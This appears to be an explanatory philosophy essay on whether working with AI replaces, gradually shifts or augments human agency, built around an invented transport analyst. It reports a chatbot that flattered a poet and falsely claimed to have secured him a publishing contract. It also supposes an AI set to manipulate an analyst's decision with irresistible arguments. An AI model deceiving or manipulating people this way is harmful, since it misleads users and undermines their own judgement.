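# Is human agency replaced or gradually shared when people think together with AI?

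## The question and three ways of working with an AI

Human agency is a person's capacity to decide what to do or believe based on their own reasons, plans and values. Epistemic agency, the part that concerns belief, covers choosing questions, weighing evidence, and deciding when to accept a claim, reject it or suspend judgement. People now do much of this with artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A doctor might discuss a diagnosis with one, or a civil servant might draft a policy with one, and both the person and the AI contribute to the conclusion. How this affects the person's agency is disputed. The AI's judgement may replace the person's, or authority may shift gradually to the AI, with no moment at which the person stops deciding. The person may also end up deciding more than before.

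### Language models, assistants and agents

Most of the systems in question run on large language models. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to build up a passage. Developers train the network on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts tokens well. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton still describe most current AI systems as essentially token predictors, but they add that such systems increasingly cope with cases unlike their training data.

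A model fresh from this training only continues text. Given the line "Should the city close the street to cars?", it may produce an answer, more questions for a residents' survey, or the start of a newspaper article, since all of these are plausible continuations. To make an assistant, developers train the model further on example conversations and on ratings of its replies, until a helpful answer in a fairly consistent voice becomes the likely continuation. The assistant is much easier to use, but it also has tendencies in what it mentions, what it leaves out and how firmly it concludes, and anyone who thinks with it is working with those tendencies too.

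An AI agent can also act over many steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how to build an agent by connecting a model to a program that gives it tools and runs a loop, so that the model can act, take in the result and act again. People mostly still supply the end goal. In Chai and Railton's examples, a passenger names the destination and the driverless car works out the route, or an engineer sets the task and a coding agent plans the steps. The agent is free to choose the sub-goals and the plan, and these choices can matter a great deal when the task is to find out what someone ought to think.

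By late 2026, AI agents can carry out long pieces of work. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs for it, though agents usually work several times faster. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents inside the company carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

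Everyday work is messier than a test. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites company figures showing that agents at OpenAI completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks that concern running trained models. In a commentary, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates task lengths from METR's benchmark that are, at a success rate of 80 per cent, 33 times those OpenAI recorded internally for matched models. The "working week" is therefore best read as a week of self-contained, checkable work. Agents do worse where no program can check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations, none of which its staff found useful, and that models were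 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### From the cyborg to the epistemic partnership

The idea of a person and a machine forming one working unit is much older than language models, and its vocabulary comes from two papers published in 1960.

The word "cyborg" comes from space medicine. *Cyborgs and Space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960) coined it for a body with added devices that regulate it without conscious attention. One proposed device senses an astronaut's blood pressure, compares it with a reference value, and releases a drug to correct the difference. Clynes and Kline wrote that an astronaut who must keep checking and adjusting things just to stay alive becomes "a slave to the machine", while automatic regulation would leave that person free to explore, create, think and feel. The machine would take over only what the astronaut never consciously decided, such as blood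 pressure. They allowed one exception. An astronaut in a psychotic episode might deny being ill and refuse medication, so they wanted a crewmate or someone on Earth to be able to trigger the dose, which means the same kind of device could also let other people overrule the astronaut.

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He was embarrassed by how much his choice of what to attempt depended on the clerical labour involved. As a remedy, *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, fix the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. If clerical labour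 had been determining which problems he chose, a machine that took it over would leave him freer to choose for himself.

Licklider saw that a partnership could turn out differently. In some large control systems of the time, the human operators did only what the engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He refused to call this symbiosis. Even in a true symbiosis, he expected the contributions of person and computer often to blend so completely that nobody could separate them neatly. For example, both might recall relevant precedents, and the computer might then suggest the course the person already favoured. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". He conceded that machines would one day outdo the brain at most of its work, and thought the partnership before then might last ten years or five hundred.

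"Cyborg" can now mean a person and an AI working so closely that their contributions to a line of thought are interleaved, and the word often doesn't imply an implant. In 2023, an AI safety proposal called cyborgism applied the idea to people who steer a text-continuing model by selecting from what it writes. "Epistemic partnership" is a broader term for a lasting arrangement in which a person and an AI system jointly produce beliefs, explanations or decisions, such as drafting every report with the same assistant for a year. Asking a chatbot a single question is too brief to count.

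The management scholar Xule Lin applies the term to science in *Cognitio Emergens* (2025), which distinguishes three modes of working with an AI. In the Directed mode, researchers define the problem and check whatever the AI returns. In the Contributory mode, the AI also raises questions and alternatives unprompted, but people keep the final say. In the Partnership mode, human and AI contributions become hard to separate. According to Lin, teams move among these modes and often retreat to the Directed one when the stakes are high. One reason they retreat is what Lin calls epistemic alienation, in which researchers formally endorse knowledge over which they have lost interpretive control.

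Lin's scheme is theoretical, but interviews give it some support. In *Classifying Epistemic Relationships in Human-AI Interaction*, Yang and Ma (2025) interviewed 31 academics about their research and teaching and sorted the answers into five relationships, including "contingent delegation", "co-agency collaboration" and "authority displacement". They also found that the roles shift with the context. However, interviews rely on people's own accounts of working with an AI, and people can be wrong about who decided what.

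### Mara's street

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Mara is an analyst in a city's transport department, and the council wants her recommendation on whether to close a shopping street to cars. She has traffic counts, crash records, and letters from shopkeepers worried about deliveries and from parents worried about the crossing. Her recommendation depends partly on facts, such as where the traffic would go instead, and partly on a value judgment about how much inconvenience to traders is acceptable in return for fewer injuries. She could work with an AI in at least three ways.

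**CONSULT.** Mara reads the file, concludes that the street should close, and writes down why. She then asks an AI assistant for facts she lacks and for the best objections to her view. The assistant might describe how other cities handled deliveries, or point out that the diverted traffic would pass a school. She judges how much weight to give each reply and writes the recommendation herself. Lin calls this the Directed mode, though it becomes partly Contributory whenever the assistant raises something she had not asked about.

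**BRAID.** Mara starts with no settled view. She writes an opening paragraph and the AI continues it. She cuts half of the continuation, rewrites a sentence, asks for another version of the next passage and carries on from there. By the afternoon, she and the AI have both worked on most of the sentences. Her opinion has formed along with the text, so there is no earlier opinion to compare it with. This is the cyborg in the modern sense, and it comes close to Lin's Partnership mode.

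**APPROVE.** Mara gives an agent the council's question and the file. The agent searches for studies, models the traffic, compares the options and writes the recommendation, which she reads and signs off. This is delegation, because she hands over the task but keeps, at least formally, the authority to set its terms and take it back. An agent of late 2026 could well do the research. But deciding whether a street ought to close takes judgement that no program can check, and models did poorly on that kind of judgement in METR's tests. Mara also risks what Lin calls epistemic alienation, because she could be signing a conclusion she could not defend if a councillor questioned her.

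The three arrangements differ in how the work is organised, not in how powerful the AI is, since the same model could serve in all of them. The amount of text the AI writes also doesn't determine how much it decides. In CONSULT, one good objection from the AI might reverse Mara's view, and in APPROVE, she might send the AI's draft back twice with instructions to weigh injuries more heavily.

### Three candidate answers

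Displacement means that decisions which used to depend on the person's reasons, goals or habits now depend on the AI's. If Mara signs whatever the agent sends, and would have signed the opposite just as readily, the agent has made the decision about the street.

Interpolation means that authority over the result passes gradually from person to AI, with no point at which human agency stops. We can picture a series of Maras, from one who writes every word of the recommendation to one who writes none, each leaving one more small choice to the AI than the one before. It would be hard to say at which Mara the recommendation stops being human.

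Augmentation means that a person's own reasons and values determine at least as much of the result with the AI as they did before. Suppose Mara has always suspected that early-morning deliveries would solve the shopkeepers' problem but never had time to work it out. With the AI, she tests the idea in an hour, finds that it holds, and builds the recommendation around it. Her hunch shapes the result, whereas without the AI she would have dropped it.

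These can all be true of one afternoon's work. In BRAID, Mara may gain on the deliveries, because she can pursue a thought of her own that she would otherwise have abandoned. But the AI's first draft may have opened with traffic delays and put injuries fourth, and if she never revisits that order, a habit of the model has replaced her own judgment about what matters most. She and the AI reworked the central paragraph eleven times, and it may be impossible to say at which revision it stopped being hers. A question about the task as a whole therefore has no single answer until someone says which parts count and for how much. The order of injuries and delays probably counts for more than the delivery timetable, since it bears more directly on whether the street closes.

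The answers also differ in kind, because displacement and augmentation are claims about where authority ends up, while interpolation is a claim about how it gets there. A gradual handover can end in complete displacement or stop halfway. Displacement and augmentation cannot both be true of the same point, however, because Mara's reasons cannot settle more of it than they used to if the AI's reasons have replaced them. Evidence could in principle decide between the two.

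### Better results and conscious machines

Whether the recommendation improves is a separate question. If Mara and the agent together are right about streets more often than Mara alone, that is a performance gain. Some papers call this "human augmentation", which can be confusing because the gain could be large even if she signs everything unread. For synergy, the pair must also outperform the AI alone. That would be some evidence that she contributes something, though she might only be catching arithmetic errors while the model's habits still determine how the considerations are weighed. Mara might also use an AI to think the problem through more fully than she ever has, decide it by her own values, and still be wrong about the traffic. Licklider predicted that people would keep the goals and the evaluation and that the pair would far outperform a person alone, but either prediction could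 come true without the other.

The answer also doesn't depend on whether the AI is conscious. Chai and Railton treat agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees, such as representing the surroundings, pursuing goals, planning, and learning from results. Their basic list doesn't include consciousness, and they are willing to credit a robotic vacuum cleaner with a very modest degree of agency. Here, an AI's "reasons" or "goals" are whatever in the system steers its output, whether or not the AI feels anything. A person can lose agency even to something with no mind. If Mara tossed a coin to decide whether to close the street, her reasons for and against closing it would play no part in the decision.

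## What agency and choice are, and what each account says about AI-assisted thinking

A coin toss is an easy case because a coin provides no reasons. When an AI gives Mara reasons and she accepts some and rejects others, it is harder to say whether the reasons that settled her recommendation were her own. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when an action belongs to the person who performs it. Most of them were not thinking of AI, and their tests lead to different conclusions about Mara.

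### Acting for a reason

In *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers written from 1963 onwards, Davidson (2001) explains an action by a pair of mental states. One is a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as a desire, a principle or a sense of duty. The other is a belief that this action is of that kind. An action is intentional when the pair causes it in the right way. Causation matters because someone can have a good reason to do something but do it for a different reason.

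Suppose Mara cares about children's safety and believes that closing the street would prevent injuries. She has a polished draft recommending the closure on her screen. If she signs it because it is there and it is nearly five o'clock, she has genuine reasons for closing the street, but they are not why she signs.

Davidson admitted that he could not say what counts as "the right way". He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slacken. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to let go, but he did not do so intentionally. Working with an AI creates many more causal routes of this kind. Mara's worry about the crossing might affect how she words a question, the wording might lead the assistant to dwell on crash statistics, and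 the statistics might then persuade her. They would look to her like independent evidence, even though her own worry had prompted them.

A person can be the agent of something without doing it intentionally. According to Davidson, a person is the agent of an event if what she did was intentional under at least one description. In his example, a man may spill his coffee on purpose. He may also tip out his cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea, in which case spilling the coffee is his action although he did not intend it. Or someone may jog his hand, in which case spilling the coffee is not his action. If Mara signs the software's draft believing that it puts injuries first, when it actually puts traffic delays first, she is like the man who thought he had tea. She has ranked delays above injuries, though unintentionally. She would be like the man whose hand was jogged only if the software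 filed the draft before she had decided anything.

By this standard Mara is the agent of the recommendation in CONSULT, BRAID and APPROVE alike, so the standard is too easy to meet to be much use in judging displacement. It does, however, limit what she can be said to have done. Davidson accepts what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect, in which a person's deeds extend to their consequences: a man who moves his finger also flicks the switch, lights the room and alerts a prowler. But if Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, and Smith does so intentionally, nobody would conclude that Jones shot Clifford. Similarly, getting someone or something to analyse the traffic does not make Mara the one who analysed it.

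### Endorsement, plans and responsiveness to reasons

An addict who takes a drug because he wants it satisfies Davidson's condition, but Harry Frankfurt thought something was still missing. Sider defines Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt’s Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A person's will is the desire that moves her to act. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire be her will. On Frankfurt's account, a person's will is free when she is moved by the desire she wants to be moved by, and when she has secured that match herself rather than by luck. The unwilling addict's will is not free because his desire for the drug moves him to act when he doesn't want it to. Frankfurt called someone with no second-order volitions a "wanton". A wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him to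 act.

In BRAID, Mara may keep one version of a passage because it reads well. If she would rather be moved by the facts about the street than by good prose, she has acted on a desire she disowns. If she has no preference either way, she has acted as what Frankfurt calls a wanton. APPROVE can do better by Frankfurt's standard. Mara may have thought hard about her own record, concluded that the agent judges traffic more reliably than she does, and decided that she wants to be guided by it. Her signature then expresses a desire she endorses, although she never weighed the case for closing this street. A familiar objection to Frankfurt has some force here, because endorsements have causes too. A year of confident, agreeable answers could have produced Mara's trust in the agent, and she would still endorse the desire she acts on.

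Davidson's later papers point to another gap, which is intending without acting. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never pick up a hammer. Davidson had once expected this plain intending to be simple, but he came to regard it as the hardest notion of all. Michael Bratman put it at the centre of his theory of agency, in which an intention is a commitment within a plan. Plans start out partial, and the planner fills them in as the time to act approaches. They must include workable means and be consistent with one another and with the planner's beliefs, and they should be stable enough that she does not reopen them at every distraction. A person directs her own conduct over time when she holds plans of this kind that tie her actions together.

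People often leave gaps in their plans for others to fill. If Mara tells the agent that injuries outrank delays, that traders must be able to receive deliveries, and that she will check the draft against both instructions, the agent is completing her plan much as a junior colleague would. If she only forwards the council's question, she has no plan for the agent to complete. BRAID has a different weakness. Each new sentence is written in response to the one before it, so by evening the draft may have ended up somewhere Mara never planned. She can fix this by stopping halfway to decide what the recommendation has to achieve.

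Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, say that a person has "guidance control" of an action when the mechanism, or process, that produces it is her own and responds to reasons. Their first version required only weak responsiveness, but the developed version requires moderate responsiveness. This means that the mechanism must recognise reasons regularly, in a pattern that makes sense, and that there must be at least some situation in which it would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Fischer, in *The Free Will Revolution*, explains that people make mechanisms their own by acquiring certain beliefs about themselves, including the belief that their choices affect the world.

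The agent in APPROVE may respond to reasons very well. If the crash records had shown fewer injuries, it would have recommended something else. But guidance control also requires the mechanism to be Mara's own, and signing the draft does not obviously make it hers. Announcing that she answers for whatever the agent sends might not be enough either. Critics of the theory have described cases in which a person takes responsibility for a suitably responsive process but, intuitively, still does not guide what it does, and a conscientious approver seems to be one of these cases. Her habit of signing is plainly her own mechanism, but to assess it we would need to know what would make her refuse. If she would refuse only a draft about the wrong street, she recognises far too few reasons to have guidance control. She does better in BRAID, where cutting half a continuation or asking for another version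 can be a response to a reason. Her control there depends on whether she would cut a bad argument as readily as a clumsy sentence.

### Values a person does not yet grasp

These accounts mostly start from a person who already has her values. Agnes Callard's 2018 account deals with people who are still acquiring theirs. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) summarises Callard's concept of aspiration as the agency through which a person works towards a value she does not yet fully understand. For example, someone who takes up serious music cannot yet say what is good about it, and her reasons are provisional because she knows she understands it poorly. She exercises agency if she comes to hold the value through her own effort to understand it.

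Mara has never cared much about streets as places to spend time. She suspects that the parents' letters are about more than crashes, and she would like to understand what else matters to them. She could stand at the crossing when school finishes, talk to people, and write several bad paragraphs about what she saw. In CONSULT, an assistant can point out what she has missed, though she has less left to learn if she comes to it with a conclusion. In BRAID, the AI may help her put a half-formed thought into words, but it may also give her a fluent paragraph about neighbourliness before she has understood anything, and she may then stop looking. In APPROVE, the recommendation can include the value of streets as places to spend time without Mara having come any closer to appreciating it.

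Ji argues that an AI assistant normally needs a goal to assist with, and that some of the most important decisions come before the person has one. The article retells the story of a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised the poems, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It told him where to meet the agent, but nobody came. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. The ambition and the work were his, but anyone learning to value something depends on accurate signs of how the attempt is going, and the chatbot had given him false ones.

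Most street closures are not decisions of this sort, so Callard's account applies less to a single recommendation than to a partnership lasting years, in which an analyst's whole idea of a good street could form.

### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | CONSULT | BRAID | APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: her beliefs and desires cause the action | Her action, and intentional | Her action, though what she overlooked is unintentional | Signing is hers; the ranking inside the draft may be unintentional |
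| Frankfurt: she endorses the desire that moves her | Hers, if she wants her own reading of the file to move her | Doubtful, if good prose moves her against her wishes | Hers, if she endorses relying on the agent |
| Bratman: her plans organise what she does | Hers | Weak, unless she stops to form a plan | Hers, if the agent completes a plan she set |
| Fischer and Ravizza: the mechanism is hers and responds to reasons | Hers | Hers, if she would cut bad arguments | Not hers, if signing is a habit |
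| Callard: her own effort brings her to the value | Possible, with less left to learn | Depends on who does the work of understanding | Absent |

CONSULT causes little trouble on any account. Whether BRAID or APPROVE causes more trouble depends on the account. Under Frankfurt's and Bratman's conditions, someone can hand over the weighing of reasons and remain fully an agent, provided that she endorsed or planned the handover. This is much harder on the other two demanding accounts, those of Fischer and Ravizza and of Callard, because her agency then depends on how she reached this particular conclusion about the street.

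Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate Mara's decision to rely on the agent from the decision about the street, whoever or whatever makes it. She can have complete control over the first and almost none over the second. Endorsement and planning are good tests for the first. Responsiveness to reasons is more useful for the second, because it can distinguish between two analysts who sign identical drafts when one would have sent back a worse draft and the other would have signed that too.

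### Whether choosing requires an alternative

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues that the principle of alternate possibilities is false. According to this principle, people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. It is a version of the idea that Mara has chosen only if she could have chosen otherwise.

In Frankfurt's first example, Jones decides to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. One version of Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts only from fear. Another would have given in to the threat, but acts on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt excuses the first and holds the second responsible, although neither could reasonably have resisted the threat. He concedes that it may be very hard in practice to tell the two apart. Mara's case may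 be just as unclear. If she had already decided on closure when a confident report recommended it, even she might not know whether she signed out of her own conviction or because the report swayed her.

A threatened man can still defy the threat, so Frankfurt constructed a case in which a man has no alternative. Black wants Jones to do something and can predict what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide as Black wishes, Black does nothing. Otherwise, Black will make him decide that way, by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never acts. Jones could not have decided otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

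An AI can play Black's role. In one version, a system has read everything Mara has ever written, follows her draft as she types, and is programmed to make sure she recommends closing the street. If it detects that she is about to decide against closure, it will show her evidence and arguments chosen because she cannot resist them, and she will change her mind. She decides for closure because of the crash records, so the system never intervenes. It must be ready to influence what she decides. If it would only alter the file after she had finished, she could still have decided against closure. Frankfurt already allows, in a footnote, for a machine programmed to do what Black does.

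*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) treats a case of this type as a small causal model. For Mara, let M be 1 if she decides for closure unaided, O be 1 if the AI overrides her, and C be 1 if the recommendation is for closure; otherwise each is 0. The AI acts only when she does not, so O = 1 − M. C = 1 whenever M or O is 1, so the result is closure whatever the value of M. On the day, M was 1 and O was 0, so Mara's decision produced the result. This is the common case of a backup that never has to act, like a second assassin who would have fired if the first had lost his nerve. In cases with a backup, asking whether the result would have been different without the person gives the wrong answer about who caused it.

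The best-known reply is a dilemma that Robert Kane and David Widerker developed separately. *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples* (Cain, 2014) quotes Kane's version. Many people who believe in free will hold that a free choice is undetermined until the moment it happens. If so, Black cannot know in advance what Jones will choose. If Black waits to find out, it is too late to intervene, and Jones had an alternative. If Black acts beforehand to guarantee the result, Jones has no alternative, but the choice is Black's doing and Jones is not responsible for it. Either way, Jones is not both responsible and without an alternative. The same reply would apply to the system that watches Mara. A defender of Frankfurt who answers that her choice was determined earlier has assumed what the opponent denies.

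Cain thinks this reply is weaker than its reputation, because "undetermined up to the moment" can mean two things. It can mean that the event was not settled at any single earlier time, or that the whole run of earlier times together did not settle it. He imagines a universe with one atom, which moves at random but never jumps, and a controller who wants it at a certain point at noon. The controller leaves the atom alone as long as it is within a tenth of a metre of the point in the last tenth of a second, within a hundredth of a metre in the last hundredth of a second, and so on without end. If the atom ever strays outside the limit, there is still time to push it back. If it never strays, it must arrive, because its motion is continuous. Yet nothing at any moment before noon settled its arrival, apart from the controller's readiness to step in. So a controller can guarantee an undetermined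 event without causing it. Human decisions may not narrow down this smoothly, however, and Cain himself still finds Frankfurt's examples highly problematic.

Philosophers disagree about whether Frankfurt-style cases are generally taken to have refuted the principle. Cova, in *Frankfurt-Style Cases User Manual*, writes that they are widely thought to have done so, while Lockie (2014), in *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases*, writes that replies to them are widely accepted. Cova also describes Neil Levy's argument that the mere presence of an intervener can be enough to remove an agent's responsibility. According to *Rescuing PAP from Widerker's Brain-Malfunction Case*, Widerker has changed his mind and now thinks the principle is probably false.

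The question about Mara can be answered without settling the dispute, because she has one kind of control and lacks another. John Martin Fischer calls the power to bring about either of two results regulative control, as opposed to guidance control. The silent AI removes Mara's regulative control but not her guidance control, since her own reading of the crash records produced the recommendation. But a council that employs an analyst so that somebody can stop a bad decision has lost that safeguard. The arrangement also looks worse over a year, because across fifty streets Mara will sometimes disagree, and the AI will then step in and replace her judgement with its goal. A real system would also sometimes misread her, which would accidentally leave her an alternative.

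Having an alternative doesn't guarantee agency either. In APPROVE, Mara can reject the draft, but if she would sign anything, that option has no effect on the outcome. Ji makes a similar point about larger decisions, where a person can have many options even though a system has already arranged which of them look sensible.

### Whether anyone chooses what to believe

Much of what Mara does with an AI ends in a belief, for instance about where the diverted traffic would go. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) treats epistemic agency as the control people have over forming and revising their beliefs. They probably don't have much. If someone offered Mara a thousand pounds to believe that no cars use the street on weekdays, she could say she believed it, and even write it in her report, but she could not believe it with the traffic counts in front of her. Examples like this are a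 standard argument against doxastic voluntarism, the view that people have voluntary control over their beliefs. If people have no such control, it seems that an AI cannot take it away from Mara.

Mara can be active in reaching her beliefs without choosing them. She decides which questions to ask, whether to order another traffic count, whose letters to read twice, and when to stop. As Chai and Railton put it, "Inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry". She can also step back from a belief and ask why she holds it. Coeckelbergh thinks that people clearly have this capacity to some extent, however the debate about voluntarism turns out, and that most of them want to use it. She doesn't have to succeed, either. Davidson points out that a miscalculation is still a calculation, something a person does intending to get it right. If Mara works out the diverted traffic and gets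 it wrong, she has exercised more epistemic agency than if she had copied the right figure without thinking about it.

Mara doesn't choose the beliefs she reaches by reflecting, any more than she chose her original ones. She does, however, choose whether to look again and where to look. She also has some choice about suspending judgement. She cannot make herself feel undecided, but she can decline to write the conclusion, tell the council that she needs another week, and go on collecting evidence. These actions often change what she ends up believing.

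So we should look for a loss of epistemic agency in these activities. In CONSULT, Mara has already done most of them before the assistant contributes. BRAID puts suspension at particular risk because the AI can always supply another sentence, and a draft can reach a conclusion before its author has decided to stop asking questions. In APPROVE, the agent does nearly all of these activities. Mara can still reject the result or send it back, which is real control if she uses it, but by then the agent has already shaped the inquiry.

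### Agency transferred and agency lost

Mara's reasons can stop settling something without another agent's reasons starting to settle it. Coeckelbergh illustrates this with Claire, who grew up among racists and believes that white people are superior, but later learns that science doesn't support this. A propagandist could use AI to profile her and send her material that reinforces her old belief. But her feeds might also happen to leave out everyone who disagrees with it, or AI tools might make it very easy to find a correlation between skin colour and success without explaining the causes. The last two can happen even if nobody wants Claire to remain a racist. In all three cases, she remains free in principle to change her mind, but doing so becomes harder.

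With the propagandist, control over Claire's beliefs passes to somebody who has a use for it, so agency is transferred. In the other versions she has less control and nobody has more, so agency is lost. Displacement can take either form. If the mayor's office had secretly instructed Mara's agent to favour closure, her say over the street would have gone to the mayor. Agency would be lost if training had left a model with a tendency, which its developers neither chose nor noticed, to discuss traffic delays before injuries. Analysts in forty cities might sign drafts in that order, and their streets would end up slightly better suited to cars without anyone having decided on that policy.

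Frankfurt had already invited readers who disliked both a human manipulator and a machine to imagine natural forces "involving no will or design at all" in the same role. Ji takes a related distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who separated opting for a new course of life from converting to it and from drifting into it. In conversion, as Ji describes it, coercion moves a person into new values. A person who drifts arrives at a new life through inertia or by following procedure. That life may turn out well, but she never faced it as a choice. An AI system can move people towards conversion or drift while leaving them with the outward signs of having opted.

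Displacement therefore does not depend on whether language models are agents, which is disputed. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree and count the ability to act without outside control as one of its dimensions. They could say that some of Mara's agency has gone to the AI. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject the idea that agency is a property a model could have more or less of. They argue that people ascribe agency to one another, and now to machines, in particular social settings, and that talk of increasingly agentic AI conveniently shifts blame from companies to their products. On their view, it would be a mistake to say that the model has acquired what Mara lost. But she has still lost it, because the ranking of delays and injuries no longer depends on what she thinks.

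The dispute matters more for who should answer for the result. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which people judged chains of events that ended in harm. When a human had set both the goal and the means, participants assigned more causal responsibility to the human, even though the human's part came earlier. When the human set only the goal and the AI chose the means, they assigned more to the AI. APPROVE follows the second arrangement, so if the closure went badly, onlookers might well blame the software first. But the experiments measured how people assign responsibility, and such judgments could be too lenient on Mara.

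The political theorist Sharon Krause would probably think so. In *Agency*, Krause objects to equating agency with intention and control, because on that view nobody is accountable for harms such as climate change, to which millions of people contribute without meaning to. She holds people answerable for effects they did not intend because, unlike hurricanes, they can respond to claims about what ought to happen. Acting also depends on others. For example, a teacher begins a course only if the students respond to her as someone beginning a course. Parks similarly objects that much work on AI still assumes a single rational subject who forms an intention and bears the responsibility. A group may also be an agent in its own right. Mara still has a part, since Krause counts individual initiative as half of agency. But she could be accountable, along with the other analysts and the developers,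 for the order of considerations in forty cities' worth of recommendations, even though none of them chose it.

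## Whether agency can pass from human to AI by degrees

It is hard to say what half the authority over a street recommendation would mean, but in robotics, control can be divided by degrees. A person and a machine can steer the same vehicle at the same time, and an engineer sets a number for how much weight each one's input gets.

### Blending two commands

Engineers call this shared control. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the term to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where engineers built systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the task and adjusted the commands. They reviewed 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024, of which 32 blend the person's input with the machine's and 12 use traded control, in which the two take turns.

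Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, put blending into a general form that they call policy blending. At every instant the robot computes one command from two:

u = (1 − a) × u_human + a × u_machine

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the robot does exactly what the person commands, and at 1 it follows only the machine's command. In the researchers' system, the machine's command is a prediction of what the person wants. The robot works out from the person's movements which object she is reaching for, plans a path to it, and mixes that path with her input. The researchers recommend raising the weight as the robot becomes more confident in its prediction. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) adds that the weight should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user.

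Suppose a car is heading for a tree. The driver steers left (−1) and the machine steers right (+1). Either command alone would be safe, but with equal weights the combined command is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0, and the car drives into the tree. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, makes the general criticism that the weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe. The rule treats the driver and the machine as each having a single plan, so it cannot represent two good routes with nothing good between them. Policy compromises can fail in the same way. If Mara favours closing the street and the AI favours leaving it open with better crossings, closing it on alternate weekdays might be worse than either, because neither the delivery firms nor the children could rely on it.

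A common fix is a safeguard that ignores any human command the machine classifies as unsafe. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes how this can go wrong. A robot is moving through a crowd waiting for lifts. Its operator hears that a lift is coming, so she knows the crowd is about to clear and tells the robot to go straight ahead. The safeguard detects people in the way and overrides her correct command because it lacks her information about the lift.

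Trautman would instead have the machine consider several possible futures for itself, the operator and the obstacles, and choose the most probable combination. The machine approaching the tree would keep the left-hand route as a slightly worse option, and the driver's steering would tip the choice towards it. Trautman proves that this method is optimal by its own measure of safety, efficiency and agreement. But a working system has to estimate the probabilities, and the lift and similar cases are thought experiments. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* describes a simpler change for a powered wheelchair, which is to blend the person's and the machine's choices of where to go next instead of their motor commands.

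The weight is also a poor measure of influence. If the machine steers at +3 while the driver steers at −1, giving the machine a weight of only a quarter cancels the driver's steering completely. In Dragan and Srinivasa's general formula, a machine that opposes a person with k times her strength cancels her input at a weight of 1/(k + 1). They also prove that this can trap her only if the machine cancels every command she could give.

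### What the weight does and does not measure

Even when both commands are equally strong, the handover can be gradual in the command but sudden in the outcome. In the tree example, the command is 2a − 1, which rises smoothly with the weight a. Suppose the tree blocks everything between −0.3 and +0.3. The car then passes on the driver's side while a is below 0.35, hits the tree between 0.35 and 0.65, and passes on the machine's side above 0.65.

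Suppose that Mara and the AI each give a verdict, 1 for closing a street and 0 for leaving it open. Software takes a weighted average, with weight a on the AI's verdict and 1 − a on Mara's, and recommends closure if the result is above 0.5. Mara wins every disagreement when a is below 0.5 and none when it is above. At exactly 0.5, every disagreement is a tie, and whoever wrote the rule for ties decides the outcome.

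The software could instead use the AI's verdict with probability a and Mara's the rest of the time. The share of disagreements settled her way would then be 1 − a, which falls evenly as a rises.

| Weight on the machine (a) | Steering command | Disagreements Mara wins if verdicts are averaged | Disagreements Mara wins, on average, by lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, passes left | all | 100% |
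| 0.25 | −0.5, passes left | all | 75% |
| 0.45 | −0.1, hits the tree | all | 55% |
| 0.55 | +0.1, hits the tree | none | 45% |
| 0.75 | +0.5, passes right | none | 25% |
| 1 | +1, passes right | none | 0% |

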